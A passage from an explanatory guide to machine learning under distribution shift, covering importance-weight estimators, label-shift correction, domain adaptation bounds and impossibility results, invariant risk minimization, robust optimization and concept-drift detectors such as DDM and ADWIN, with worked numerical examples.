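The fitted model doesn't depend on the held-back example, so the example is a fresh draw from the training distribution and the weighting identity applies to it. Holding back one example at a time therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. This holds for any loss function and any type of model, provided the weights are correct.

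To test the method, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller fitted straight lines to a curve. The training inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. They tried eleven values of λ on 150 training examples and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Choosing λ by weighted cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation. Picking the best λ in hindsight would have given 0.069, and noise in the outputs accounts for about 0.063 of that.

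This success is striking because, by the formula above, the 150 examples count as only about 10. But fitting a straight line with one input requires estimating only two numbers. Kimura and Hino cite less encouraging experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016), in which weighted estimates were consistently below the true error. Rare, heavy weights are a likely reason. In the normal example with m = 2, 84% of training examples have a weight below 1, and the average reaches 1 only because a few weights are very large. A typical sample contains too few of these, so the estimated risk is usually too low.

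### Four ways to estimate the ratio

In practice the weights are unknown. They can be estimated by estimating the density of inputs in use and in training, then dividing the first by the second, but a small error in a small training density can change the weight a lot. If the true densities at some input are 0.10 in use and 0.01 in training, the weight should be 10. Estimating the training density as 0.005 doubles the weight to 20.

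Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, therefore appeal to Vapnik's principle, the advice not to solve a harder problem on the way to an easier one. Estimating the two densities is the harder problem, because they determine their ratio but can't be recovered from it, so it makes sense to estimate the ratio directly. All four methods below do this using only unlabelled inputs from both populations.

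**Kernel mean matching** looks for weights that make the training inputs resemble the test inputs on average. Matching plain averages isn't enough, because two distributions can have the same mean and different spreads. The method instead places a smooth bump, or kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), on every input. It then chooses a weight rᵢ for each training input so that the weighted training bumps add up to nearly the same surface as the test bumps:

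minimise over r: ‖ (1/n_train) Σᵢ rᵢ K(xᵢ, ·) − (1/n_test) Σⱼ K(xⱼ, ·) ‖²

Here i runs over training inputs and j over test inputs. Developers usually also require the weights to be non-negative, to average 1 and to stay below some ceiling. With enough data, the solution approaches the true ratio. The main difficulty is choosing the width σ of the bumps. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, in *Density Ratio Estimation*, a review that preceded their book, report that nobody knew a sound way to do this. The popular choice, the median distance between inputs, has no strong justification.

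**KLIEP**, the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure, comes from Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. If ŵ is a good estimate of the ratio, then ŵ(x) p_train(x) should be close to p_test(x). KLIEP measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

∫ p_test log [p_test / (ŵ p_train)] = ∫ p_test log (p_test / p_train) − ∫ p_test log ŵ

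Only the last term depends on ŵ, and an average over the test inputs can estimate it. The developer therefore proceeds as follows:

1. Write ŵ(x) as a sum of bumps centred on test inputs, ŵ(x) = Σ αₗ K(x, cₗ), with every αₗ at least 0.
2. Choose the αₗ to maximise the average of log ŵ over the test inputs.
3. While doing so, keep the average of ŵ over the training inputs equal to 1, so that ŵ p_train remains a probability density.

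For the retirement town, this means maximising 0.8 log a + 0.2 log b subject to 0.5a + 0.5b = 1, where a is the weight of an old patient and b that of a young one. The solution is a = 1.6 and b = 0.4, which are the correct weights. Any local maximum of this problem is also the global maximum, so a simple search finds the best solution.

KLIEP also has a natural way of choosing the width σ, which is to hold back some test inputs and pick the value that gives them the highest average log ŵ. Test inputs need no labels, so they are often plentiful. In one sentence, the 2008 paper describes minimising this score, but the method requires maximising it.

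**Least-squares fitting** minimises the average squared error of the weights over the training distribution. Expanding the square gives

∫ (ŵ − w)² p_train = ∫ ŵ² p_train − 2 ∫ ŵ p_test + a constant

because w p_train = p_test. The unknown ratio has disappeared from everything except the constant, so the developer can minimise the average of ŵ² over training inputs minus twice the average of ŵ over test inputs. If ŵ is a sum of bumps and the developer allows negative coefficients, this amounts to solving a set of linear equations, which is fast. The method supports cross-validation, and Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of Kernel-Based Least-Squares Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that a kernel version compared favourably with other estimators.

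**The classifier trick** is the easiest to carry out. The developer pools the two sets of inputs, labels each one "training" or "test", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (n_train / n_test) × P(test | x) / P(training | x)

Suppose there are 100 training patients, 50 of them old, and 50 patients from the retirement town, 40 of them old. If the two groups are pooled, the odds that an old patient comes from the town are 40 to 50, or 0.8. Multiplying by 100/50 to correct for the different sample sizes gives a weight of 1.6. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can estimate these odds, but the probabilities need to be accurate, not just on the right side of one half. In their review, Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori expect that the classifier will usually have the wrong form, and in that case they prefer fitting the ratio itself.

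The classifier method is still a good first step because it also shows whether the two groups overlap enough for reweighting. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly, they barely overlap, and reweighting will fail whichever estimator is used.

Having many inputs is less of a problem for estimation if the two populations differ in only a few combinations of those inputs. Sugiyama and Kawanabe devote a chapter to finding these combinations and estimating the ratio from them alone. In the 100-input example, the ratio depends only on the sum of the inputs. Knowing this would make the weights much easier to estimate, but the effective share of the data would still be 1.8%.

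### Correcting label shift

Neither book has a chapter on label shift, which needs weights that depend on the class: w(y) = p_test(y) / p_train(y). Using age weights at the research hospital would be a mistake, because weights of 1.2 for old patients and 0.8 for young ones imply that 28% of patients there are ill, when half are.

The class weights are harder to find because the new data have no labels. The solution of Lipton and colleagues (2018) uses the mistakes of an existing classifier. Let C be its confusion matrix on held-out training data, where the entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of all cases that the classifier puts in class i and that truly belong to class j. Let μᵢ be the share of new inputs that it puts in class i. Under label shift, the classifier treats members of a given class the same way in both populations, so

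μᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ wⱼ, or C w = μ, which gives w = C⁻¹μ

Take a crude classifier that calls every old patient ill and every young patient healthy. In training, 20% of all patients are old and ill, 30% old and healthy, 5% young and ill, and 45% young and healthy. At the hospital, 60% of patients are old, so the equations are

0.20 w_ill + 0.30 w_healthy = 0.60
0.05 w_ill + 0.45 w_healthy = 0.40

The solution is w_ill = 2 and w_healthy = 2/3. This doubles the share of ill patients from 25% in the training data to the correct 50%. Retraining with these weights also gives the correct risk for old patients, 0.67.

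The method worked in this example even though the classifier was wrong about 35% of the training patients, but it does need the predictions to depend clearly on the true class. If a classifier flagged 51% of ill patients and 49% of healthy ones, the share it flagged would on average lie between 49% and 51% however many patients were ill, and chance alone would move it by more than that in a sample of a few hundred. The error bound that Kimura and Hino reproduce reflects this by growing with 1/λ_min², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of C and approaches zero as the predictions become uninformative.

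An older method, from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. It starts with the class shares in the training data and estimates new shares by averaging the predicted probabilities over the new inputs. It then adjusts every prediction to those shares by Bayes' rule and repeats both steps until the shares stop changing. At the hospital, the estimated share of ill patients rises from 25% to 28%, then 31%, and eventually reaches 50%. The method avoids inverting a matrix, but it depends on well-calibrated probabilities.

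### Why large neural networks often ignore the weights

The methods in the 2012 books suit models that are too simple to fit every training example. Modern neural networks usually can fit every example, which changes the effect of importance weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), by Byrd and Lipton, tested weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 across several types of network and dataset. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough training, the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

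A rough calculation shows why. With the usual classification loss, an example that the network already classifies correctly with score s adds about exp(−s) to the total. A weight of 256 turns this into 256 exp(−s), which is about exp(−(s − 5.5)), so the weight has the same effect as lowering the score by 5.5. As training continues and the scores grow, this fixed reduction matters less.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. This fits the calculation, because the penalty stops the scores from growing indefinitely. But it also makes the weights' influence depend on a penalty chosen for other reasons. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account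 based on the kinds of solution that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards.

*Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) reports that weighting still often gets worse with complex data and deep models. The paper builds on dynamic importance weighting, which re-estimates the weights for each small batch of training examples. The method compares the network's learned features instead of raw inputs, so it works with fewer and more relevant dimensions. It aims to correct changes in the whole joint distribution, which requires a small validation set from the new population. The earlier version used kernel mean matching, and the 2026 paper extends the method to other estimators.

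Weights can still make a large difference in some settings. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies learning from sets of unlabelled data with different class proportions. Its method did better with weights than without. In one experiment on handwritten digits, part of the training data was unlike anything in the test distribution, and the method correctly gave those images low weights.

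This doesn't contradict Byrd and Lipton, because a weight of zero removes an example for good, while a weight of 1/256 only makes the network fit it later. For deep networks, weighting therefore looks more promising for discarding irrelevant data than for adjusting the balance between relevant examples.

### Decisions the books leave open

Sugiyama and Kawanabe assume covariate shift throughout, so the developer has to judge whether it holds. If it doesn't, as at the research hospital, the corrected model would still be wrong even if KLIEP estimated the age weights perfectly.

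They also limit their method to models that are "approximately correct". In their opening chapter, they call it meaningless to analyse a straight line fitted to a wildly fluctuating curve, but they set no threshold for how wrong a model may be.

Data cannot fully determine which method of estimating the weights to use. Weighted cross-validation cannot choose between these methods because it can compare prediction models only once the weights are fixed, as Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) explain. KLIEP's own score measures how well the weights match the new inputs, not whether they improve predictions.

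Finally, practitioners have to decide when the effective sample size is too small for reweighting to be worthwhile. They can calculate it before training and compare it with the number of new cases they could label. If a thousand old examples have an effective sample size of 18 in the new population, labelling 50 new cases will probably be more informative, and those labels can also show whether p(y|x) has changed.

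## What does the theory of domain adaptation guarantee?

The theory of domain adaptation gives an upper bound on the error rate that a model trained on a source domain can have on a target domain. Unlike reweighting for covariate shift, it allows p(y|x) to change as well as p(x).

Students often meet this theory in surveys of transfer learning, which means using what was learned on one problem to help with another. The standard early survey is *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (2010), in which Pan and Yang sort methods by whether the domain or the task changes and warn that transfer from an unrelated source can make results worse. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), by Redko, Morvant and colleagues, covers the theory itself, condensing their 2019 book and leaving out the proofs. In their email example, the task changes if the same mailbox needs a hoax detector instead of a spam filter,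 but only the domain changes if one user's spam filter moves to another user's mailbox, which is domain adaptation. They describe the harm as misclassification, as when a filter trained on work email treats personal messages as spam.

Redko and colleagues' formal definition of an unchanged task requires p(y|x) to stay the same, which would limit domain adaptation to covariate shift. But many of the theorems they cover allow p(y|x) to change.

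### The bound

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who measure the harm of shift as extra classification error. They consider problems with two classes and a developer who picks a classifier h from some fixed collection H, such as all straight-line boundaries. For every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The terms are:

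- ε_T(h), the target error, is the share of target cases that h gets wrong.
- ε_S(h), the source error, is the share of source cases that h gets wrong.
- d, the divergence, compares how often classifiers disagree in the two domains. For any pair in H, take the share of inputs on which they disagree in the source and in the target. The largest gap between these shares, over all pairs, is ½d.
- λ, the joint error, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

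A classifier with a source error of 0.05 has a target error of at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.28 if half the divergence is 0.20 and the joint error is 0.03.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error.

1. If h is wrong about a target case, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree.
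2. By the definition of d, that share is at most ½d more than the share of source inputs on which they disagree.
3. If h and h* disagree about a source case, one of them must be wrong. So they disagree on at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the source cases.

Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

The bound is useful only if some classifier is nearly perfect in both domains. The patient example from earlier shows why. Age alone cannot settle who is ill, so even the best classifier makes many mistakes, and λ counts them in both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a version that replaces λ with the average gap between the two domains' values of p(y|x). Here are both bounds for the classifier that calls nobody ill, which has a source error of 0.25:

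| New population | True error | Bound with joint error λ | Bound with gap in p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement town | 0.34 | 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.59 = 1.14 | 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.55 |
| Research hospital | 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.65 = 1.00 | 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.56 |
| Vaccinated town | 0.15 | 0.25 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.65 | 0.25 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.35 |

The bound with λ is useless in the retirement town and at the hospital because it is at least 1, and an error can never exceed 1. Zhao and colleagues' version is tighter here, but to use it the developer still has to know how p(y|x) has changed.

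### Which terms can a developer measure?

The source error is easy to estimate from labelled source data. To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, similar to the classifier method for estimating importance weights. If the best classifier misclassifies a fraction e of each group, then d = 2(1 − 2e). A divergence of 0.40, as in the numerical example, means that the classifier is wrong 40% of the time, so the domains are hard to tell apart. If the classifier is never wrong, ½d is 1 and the bound is useless, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

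The estimated divergence depends on which classifiers the developer allows. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two intermingled sets of points that a straight line cannot separate but a curved boundary separates fairly well. A richer collection H can therefore raise the divergence while lowering the joint error. Strictly, the bound needs a domain classifier that can pick out any region where two members of H disagree. Finding the best one is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers, so Ben-David and colleagues used an ordinary linear classifier in their experiments, and this can underestimate the divergence.

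They tested the theory on Amazon reviews, predicting whether a review of clothing was positive from reviews of other products. More distant sources did give higher errors. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was above 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The full theorem also adds a term for estimating the divergence from a finite sample:

4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. For the reviews, v was 1,601 and m was at least 5,000. With m at 5,000, this term is almost 10. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. They use it to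 show which quantities matter, and it works much better for that than for certifying that a model is safe.

The joint error is a bigger obstacle because it includes the target error of h*, which nobody can calculate without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough target labels to estimate the joint error accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For the reviews, they assumed it was negligible because words such as "great" are positive whatever the product. Most later theorems have the same problem. In Redko and colleagues' table of learning bounds, about two-thirds of the entries contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

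A few target labels can still help. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a weighted mixture of source and target errors. With figures close to those of the review data, once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, their bound is lowest when training ignores the source, however much source data is available. By then the target data alone give a smaller error than the bias from the source would allow.

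### Training a network to hide the domain

The bound suggests a way to train neural networks. If a network can represent inputs so that the two domains look alike, the divergence between the representations will be small. Ganin and Lempitsky developed this idea in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gave the method its usual name. The network has three parts:

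1. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, its features.
2. A label predictor learns to predict the label from the features, using source examples.
3. A domain classifier learns to predict from the features whether an input came from the source or the target.

A gradient reversal layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes features forward unchanged, but during training it multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by −μ before passing it back to the extractor. The domain classifier therefore gets better at telling the domains apart while the extractor changes its features to make this harder. In effect, the extractor minimises the label loss minus μ times the domain loss.

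Changing the features is risky because it also changes the joint error. Zhao and colleagues show this with a simple example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors in either domain.

Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But the source label is now 1 above ½, while the target label is 1 below ½. Every classifier that uses these features is right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other. Its two errors therefore always add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target case wrong. The bound still holds, because the joint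 error has risen from 0 to 1, but a developer without target labels would see only a perfect source score and zero divergence.

Matching the features is also harmful whenever the classes are more common in one domain than in the other. If 25% of source patients and 50% of target patients are ill, a classifier using matched features must call the same share of patients ill in both places. Whatever that share is, the two error rates add up to at least 0.25. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this total:

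ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(D_labels − D_features)²

D_labels is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the domains' label distributions, and D_features is the same distance between their feature distributions. This distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For these patients the formula gives a bound of only about 0.02, so the simple count gives a much stronger one. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't always the tightest possible.

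They also trained small networks on three sets of handwritten and street-number digits, adapting from one set to another. In all four experiments, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. These networks are now old and tiny, but the theorem doesn't depend on their size. In practice, a developer without target labels can't see when target accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

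*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion and gave examples in which ordinary training on the source alone does better. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposed matching features within each class, so that the mix of classes can differ between source and target. This avoids the problem with the patients, but the developer must now make assumptions about the classes of the unlabelled target inputs.

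### What no algorithm can do

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a better algorithm cannot, in general, avoid these problems. The paper considers any method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, in any fixed amounts, and three assumptions that might make it succeed: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small joint error.

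In plain words, the two theorems are:

- Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough.
- Covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough.

In both cases, for every learning method there is a problem on which it has at least a 50% chance of misclassifying at least half of the target examples. The 2010 bound shows that a small divergence and a small joint error are together sufficient, without also assuming covariate shift.

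The proof for a small divergence develops Ben-David's odd-and-even example from the 2009 book. The source is the odd numbers, all labelled 0, the target is the even numbers, and the learner chooses among cut-off rules. With many numbers, any interval holds nearly the same share of the odds as of the evens, so the divergence is tiny. The even numbers could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and both cases satisfy covariate shift. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its target errors in the two cases must add up to 1, and at least one of them is half or more. Only the joint error differs between the cases, and the learner cannot measure it.

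Putting the whole target in a region that holds very little of the source keeps the joint error small, because a classifier can then get every target case right with only a few mistakes on the source, whichever labels the target has. This holds in both worlds, and again the learner cannot tell them apart.

Ben-David and his co-authors also criticise reweighting. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All the target inputs lie above 0.9. The developer must choose a cut-off below which the model predicts 1 and above which it predicts 0. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting ignores source inputs below 0.9, so the model predicts 1 for every target input. If the target labels are all 1, reweighting is always right and ordinary training is always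 wrong. If they are all 0, the results are reversed, and the developer can't tell from the available data which case is real.

The conclusion that reweighting cannot be trusted is a little harsh. In the case where reweighting fails, p(y|x) has changed, and the method assumes it stays the same.

These theorems concern worst cases, and Ben-David and his co-authors accept that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. The theorems are also consistent with the success of weighting when source and target overlap and data are plentiful, but the amount of data needed can be enormous. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also identifies settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often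 much cheaper than labelled ones.

### Looking for what stays the same

In domain generalization, a developer has no target data but has labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals. One approach is to look for a relation between inputs and labels that holds in all of these environments and hope that it also holds in new ones.

The best-known method of this kind is Arjovsky and colleagues' *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), usually shortened to IRM. It looks for features Φ for which the same final classifier β is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises the average over environments e of

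R_e(Φ, β) + μ‖∇_β R_e(Φ, β)‖²

R_e is the risk in environment e. The second part measures how steeply that risk changes with β. If β is already the best classifier for an environment, the slope is zero and there is no penalty.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the standard test, which uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly by its shape scores 75%. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses colour alone therefore averages 85% in training and scores 10% in the test environment.

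IRM can reject colour because colour's reliability varies between the training environments. Colour predicts the label with odds of 4 to 1 in one and 9 to 1 in the other, so no single β is best in both. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in each. As intended, Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM model did worse than an ordinary one in training and better in the test. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) points out that p(y|x) differs between these environments, so this is not covariate shift and importance weights based on the inputs would not fix it.

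The guarantee for invariant risk minimization (IRM) depends on having enough training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere and others vary with the environment. If inputs are a linear mixture of these features, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the varying features only when there are more environments than varying features. With 1,000 varying features, IRM would need at least 1,001 environments. With fewer, some combination of the varying features looks stable across all the training environments, and using it lowers the training risk.

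The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features in a region near the training data and behaves like an ordinary model everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is close to zero because almost no training examples fall outside that region. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every input does. If the relationship between the varying features and the label also reverses strongly enough, which is the kind of shift IRM was meant to handle, the predictor is wrong more than 95% of the time.

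The result shows that the IRM objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Still, the objective doesn't rule out bad solutions, as a guarantee would have to. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reports failures of the practical version on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape is not. Blei (2026), in *Invariance, Causality, and Applications*, still gives IRM a week of a doctoral seminar at Columbia, after two weeks on invariance itself.

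### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization takes a more direct approach. The developer lists the distributions that might occur, as a set 𝒬, and picks the model whose worst risk is lowest:

min over f, max over Q in 𝒬: E_Q[L(f(x), y)]

The minimax spam filter in the 2009 book applied the same principle to deleted words. The guarantee is simply that the risk under any distribution in 𝒬 cannot exceed the worst-case risk over 𝒬.

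Suppose a clinic expects to serve either the original patients or those at the research hospital. Calling nobody ill gives an error of 25% among the original patients and 50% among the hospital's. Calling every old patient ill gives 35% and 30%. The second rule has the lower worst-case error, so the clinic adopts it and can count on an error of at most 35% in either population or any mixture of the two. However, this rule makes ten more mistakes per hundred original patients than the first, with no benefit if the hospital population never appears.

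Hashimoto's *CS329D*, a Stanford course on distribution shift, covers this pessimism in its lectures on minimax methods. The course is a good way to learn the whole theory, since it also assigns the 2010 bound, domain-adversarial training and IRM. Its readings on worst cases include *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, whose subtitle stresses regularisation. Large networks need regularisation here for much the same reason as in reweighting. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so there is no worst group left to improve.

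The choice of 𝒬 matters more than the optimisation. If a vaccine then halves the risk for old patients, the clinic's cautious rule is wrong about 45% of them all, above the promised 35%, because 𝒬 did not include that population. The other guarantees depend on similar judgements, such as that p(y|x) stays the same, that one classifier suits both domains, or that everything that can vary does vary across the training environments. Unlabelled data cannot settle these questions, so a student should ask what could change where a model will be used before asking which theorem applies.

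## How do surveys and engineering books teach drift over time?

The theory of domain adaptation compares two fixed populations, but a model in daily use receives a stream of cases from a population that can change at any time. Surveys of data-stream mining teach this problem to people who build programs that keep learning from new examples, while engineering books are for people who maintain finished models.

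*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) is still the best place to start. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers more recent work and has more on detection. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) test 15 methods on the same data in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. All three describe the harm from drift as falling accuracy, and Lu and colleagues also include the poor decisions that result.

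### Real drift, virtual drift and four patterns

In these surveys, concept drift means any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Real drift changes p(y|x). Virtual drift is usually another name for covariate shift, although Gama and colleagues found several conflicting definitions of it. In their example, a program selects property news for a reader looking for a flat. If a new editor changes the writing style, the drift is virtual. If the reader buys a home and starts looking for holiday houses instead, the drift is real, even though the articles have not changed.

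In the running patient example, the retirement town has virtual drift, the vaccinated town has real drift, and the research hospital has both. The two kinds are easy to confuse. Khan and Sadaoui give shoppers' holiday spending as an example of real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as an example of virtual drift, which seems reversed. Holiday spending changes the inputs, while a new tactic can turn a once harmless pattern of payments into a sign of fraud.

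The surveys also sort drift by how it unfolds:

- Sudden: a factory replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration.
- Incremental: a sensor wears out, so its readings pass through many intermediate stages.
- Gradual: a reader moves from one interest to another but keeps going back to the first for a while.
- Recurring: an old pattern returns, as in fashion.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) criticises such labels because somebody has to decide how fast "sudden" is, and because they seem to assume stable periods between drifts. It proposes measuring drift instead. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) warns that drift can make a fixed model useless, and summarises the main measures. Magnitude is the distance between the distributions at the start and end of a period, and path length is the sum of the distances between the distributions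 at successive points in that period. If the share of old patients rises from 50% to 80% each winter and falls back by summer, the path length over the year is above zero but the magnitude is zero, so a developer who looked only at magnitude would miss the winter change.

### Predicting, diagnosing and forgetting

Gama and colleagues describe adaptive learning as a cycle. The model predicts an output, the true label arrives later, and the program measures the error and may update the model. Updating also involves forgetting old examples, because they can contradict new ones.

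The simplest way to forget old data is to train only on a window of recent examples. A shorter window lets the model adapt faster but makes it less accurate in stable periods, because it has less data to learn from. Another way is to weight examples by age, giving one that is j steps old the weight exp(−λj). With λ = 0.01, an example 100 steps old has a weight of 0.37, and the effective sample size never exceeds about 200, however long the stream runs.

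Gama and colleagues call both methods blind because they forget old data at a constant rate whether or not anything has changed. Informed methods adapt only when a detector signals a change. They can then replace the whole model or, with a decision tree, only the affected branch. When patterns recur, they can reuse stored models.

Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge race for driverless cars, had to recognise drivable ground by its colour. Its software adjusted its colour models gradually as the light changed, and quickly replaced them when the car moved from a paved road to an unpaved one.

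### The Drift Detection Method

The best-known detector comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), who describe the harm of drift as a rising error rate. If nothing changes, a learning program's error rate should fall or level off as it sees more examples, so a clear rise suggests drift. The method works as follows:

1. After each prediction, wait for the true label and record whether the model was wrong.
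2. Calculate the error rate p over all n examples in the current period, and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
3. Remember p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was at its lowest.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start storing examples.
5. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare a drift, train a new model on the stored examples and start counting again. If the error falls back first, treat the warning as a false alarm.

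Suppose the lowest error is 0.10, over 1,000 examples. Then s_min = √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000) = 0.0095, so the warning comes at 0.119 and the alarm at 0.128. If the model then starts getting 30% of cases wrong, and the errors arrive evenly, the warning comes after about 50 new examples and the alarm after about 105. The new model therefore starts with only about 55 training examples.

A long stable period makes this detector slow, because p averages over the whole period. After 10,000 examples with an error of 0.10, the detector would take about 310 more examples to signal the same change. Khan and Sadaoui describe a later version, the Reactive Drift Detection Method, which avoids this delay by discarding old examples.

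Gama, Medas and colleagues attach confidence levels of 95% and 99% to the two thresholds, but these seem too high. Since s appears on both sides of the comparison, the error rate p has to rise by only about one standard error for a warning and two for an alarm. The program also repeats the comparison after every example, which makes a false alarm more likely.

The experiments were still encouraging. On an artificial task whose rule changes twice, a decision tree's final error was 0.265 without the detector and 0.016 with it. A perceptron, which can learn only straight boundaries, gained little on most tasks, probably because it was too simple for several of them. On census data from a single point in time, the method correctly raised no alarm.

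The test on real data used two and a half years of Australian electricity prices. The task was to predict whether prices were above or below their recent average. On the final day, the method made 5 mistakes in 48 cases, compared with 6 for a decision tree trained on the last year and 9 for one trained on all the data. The final week is better evidence because it has 336 cases. The method made 67 mistakes that week, compared with 83 for the tree trained on the last year and 79 for the one trained on all the data.

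### ADWIN's adaptive window

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a 2007 method by Bifet and Gavaldà, sets the length of its window automatically. Each entry in the window is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right.

1. Add the newest result to the window W.
2. Consider the possible ways of cutting W into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁.
3. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε for some cut, drop the older part.
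4. Otherwise, keep everything and let the window grow.

The threshold is

ε = √[ln(4|W|/δ) / 2m], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here |W| is the length of the window and δ sets the method's tolerance for false alarms. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. The survey by Gama and colleagues gives m as twice this value, which makes the threshold too low by a factor of 1.4, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer justifies it.

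For the same jump from 0.10 to 0.30 after 1,000 examples, with δ at the survey's suggested value of 0.2, ADWIN's threshold is 0.23 after 100 new examples, so a gap of 0.20 isn't enough. ADWIN drops the old data at around the 145th new example, and by the 200th the threshold is 0.17. This is slower than the Drift Detection Method. But after 10,000 stable examples, ADWIN would need only about 155 new ones, half as many as the Drift Detection Method, because it compares the new results with the old ones instead of averaging them together.

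No drift detector is best on all data. In one group of five detectors that Khan and Sadaoui tested, the one based on Fisher's exact test did best on artificial data with sudden drift and worst on the real electricity and network-traffic data. Changing the classifier often mattered more than changing the detector, since a decision tree designed for data streams generally beat a simpler model whichever detector was used.

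Two papers from 2026 raise more basic doubts. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) concerns adaptive classifiers that defeat drift detectors. This could happen because a classifier that updates after every example may correct itself before its error rises enough to trigger an alarm. That is harmless if the goal is accuracy, but not if someone relies on the alarm to learn that the world has changed.

*The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that detecting concept drift is an ill-posed problem, meaning it has no single well-defined answer. One difficulty is that the result can depend on the choice of window. A shop's Saturday customers differ from its Friday customers, so a detector that compares days will find drift every weekend, while one that compares whole weeks may find none. Neither is wrong, and the shop can't tell from the data alone which comparison it needs.

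### Late labels and fair tests

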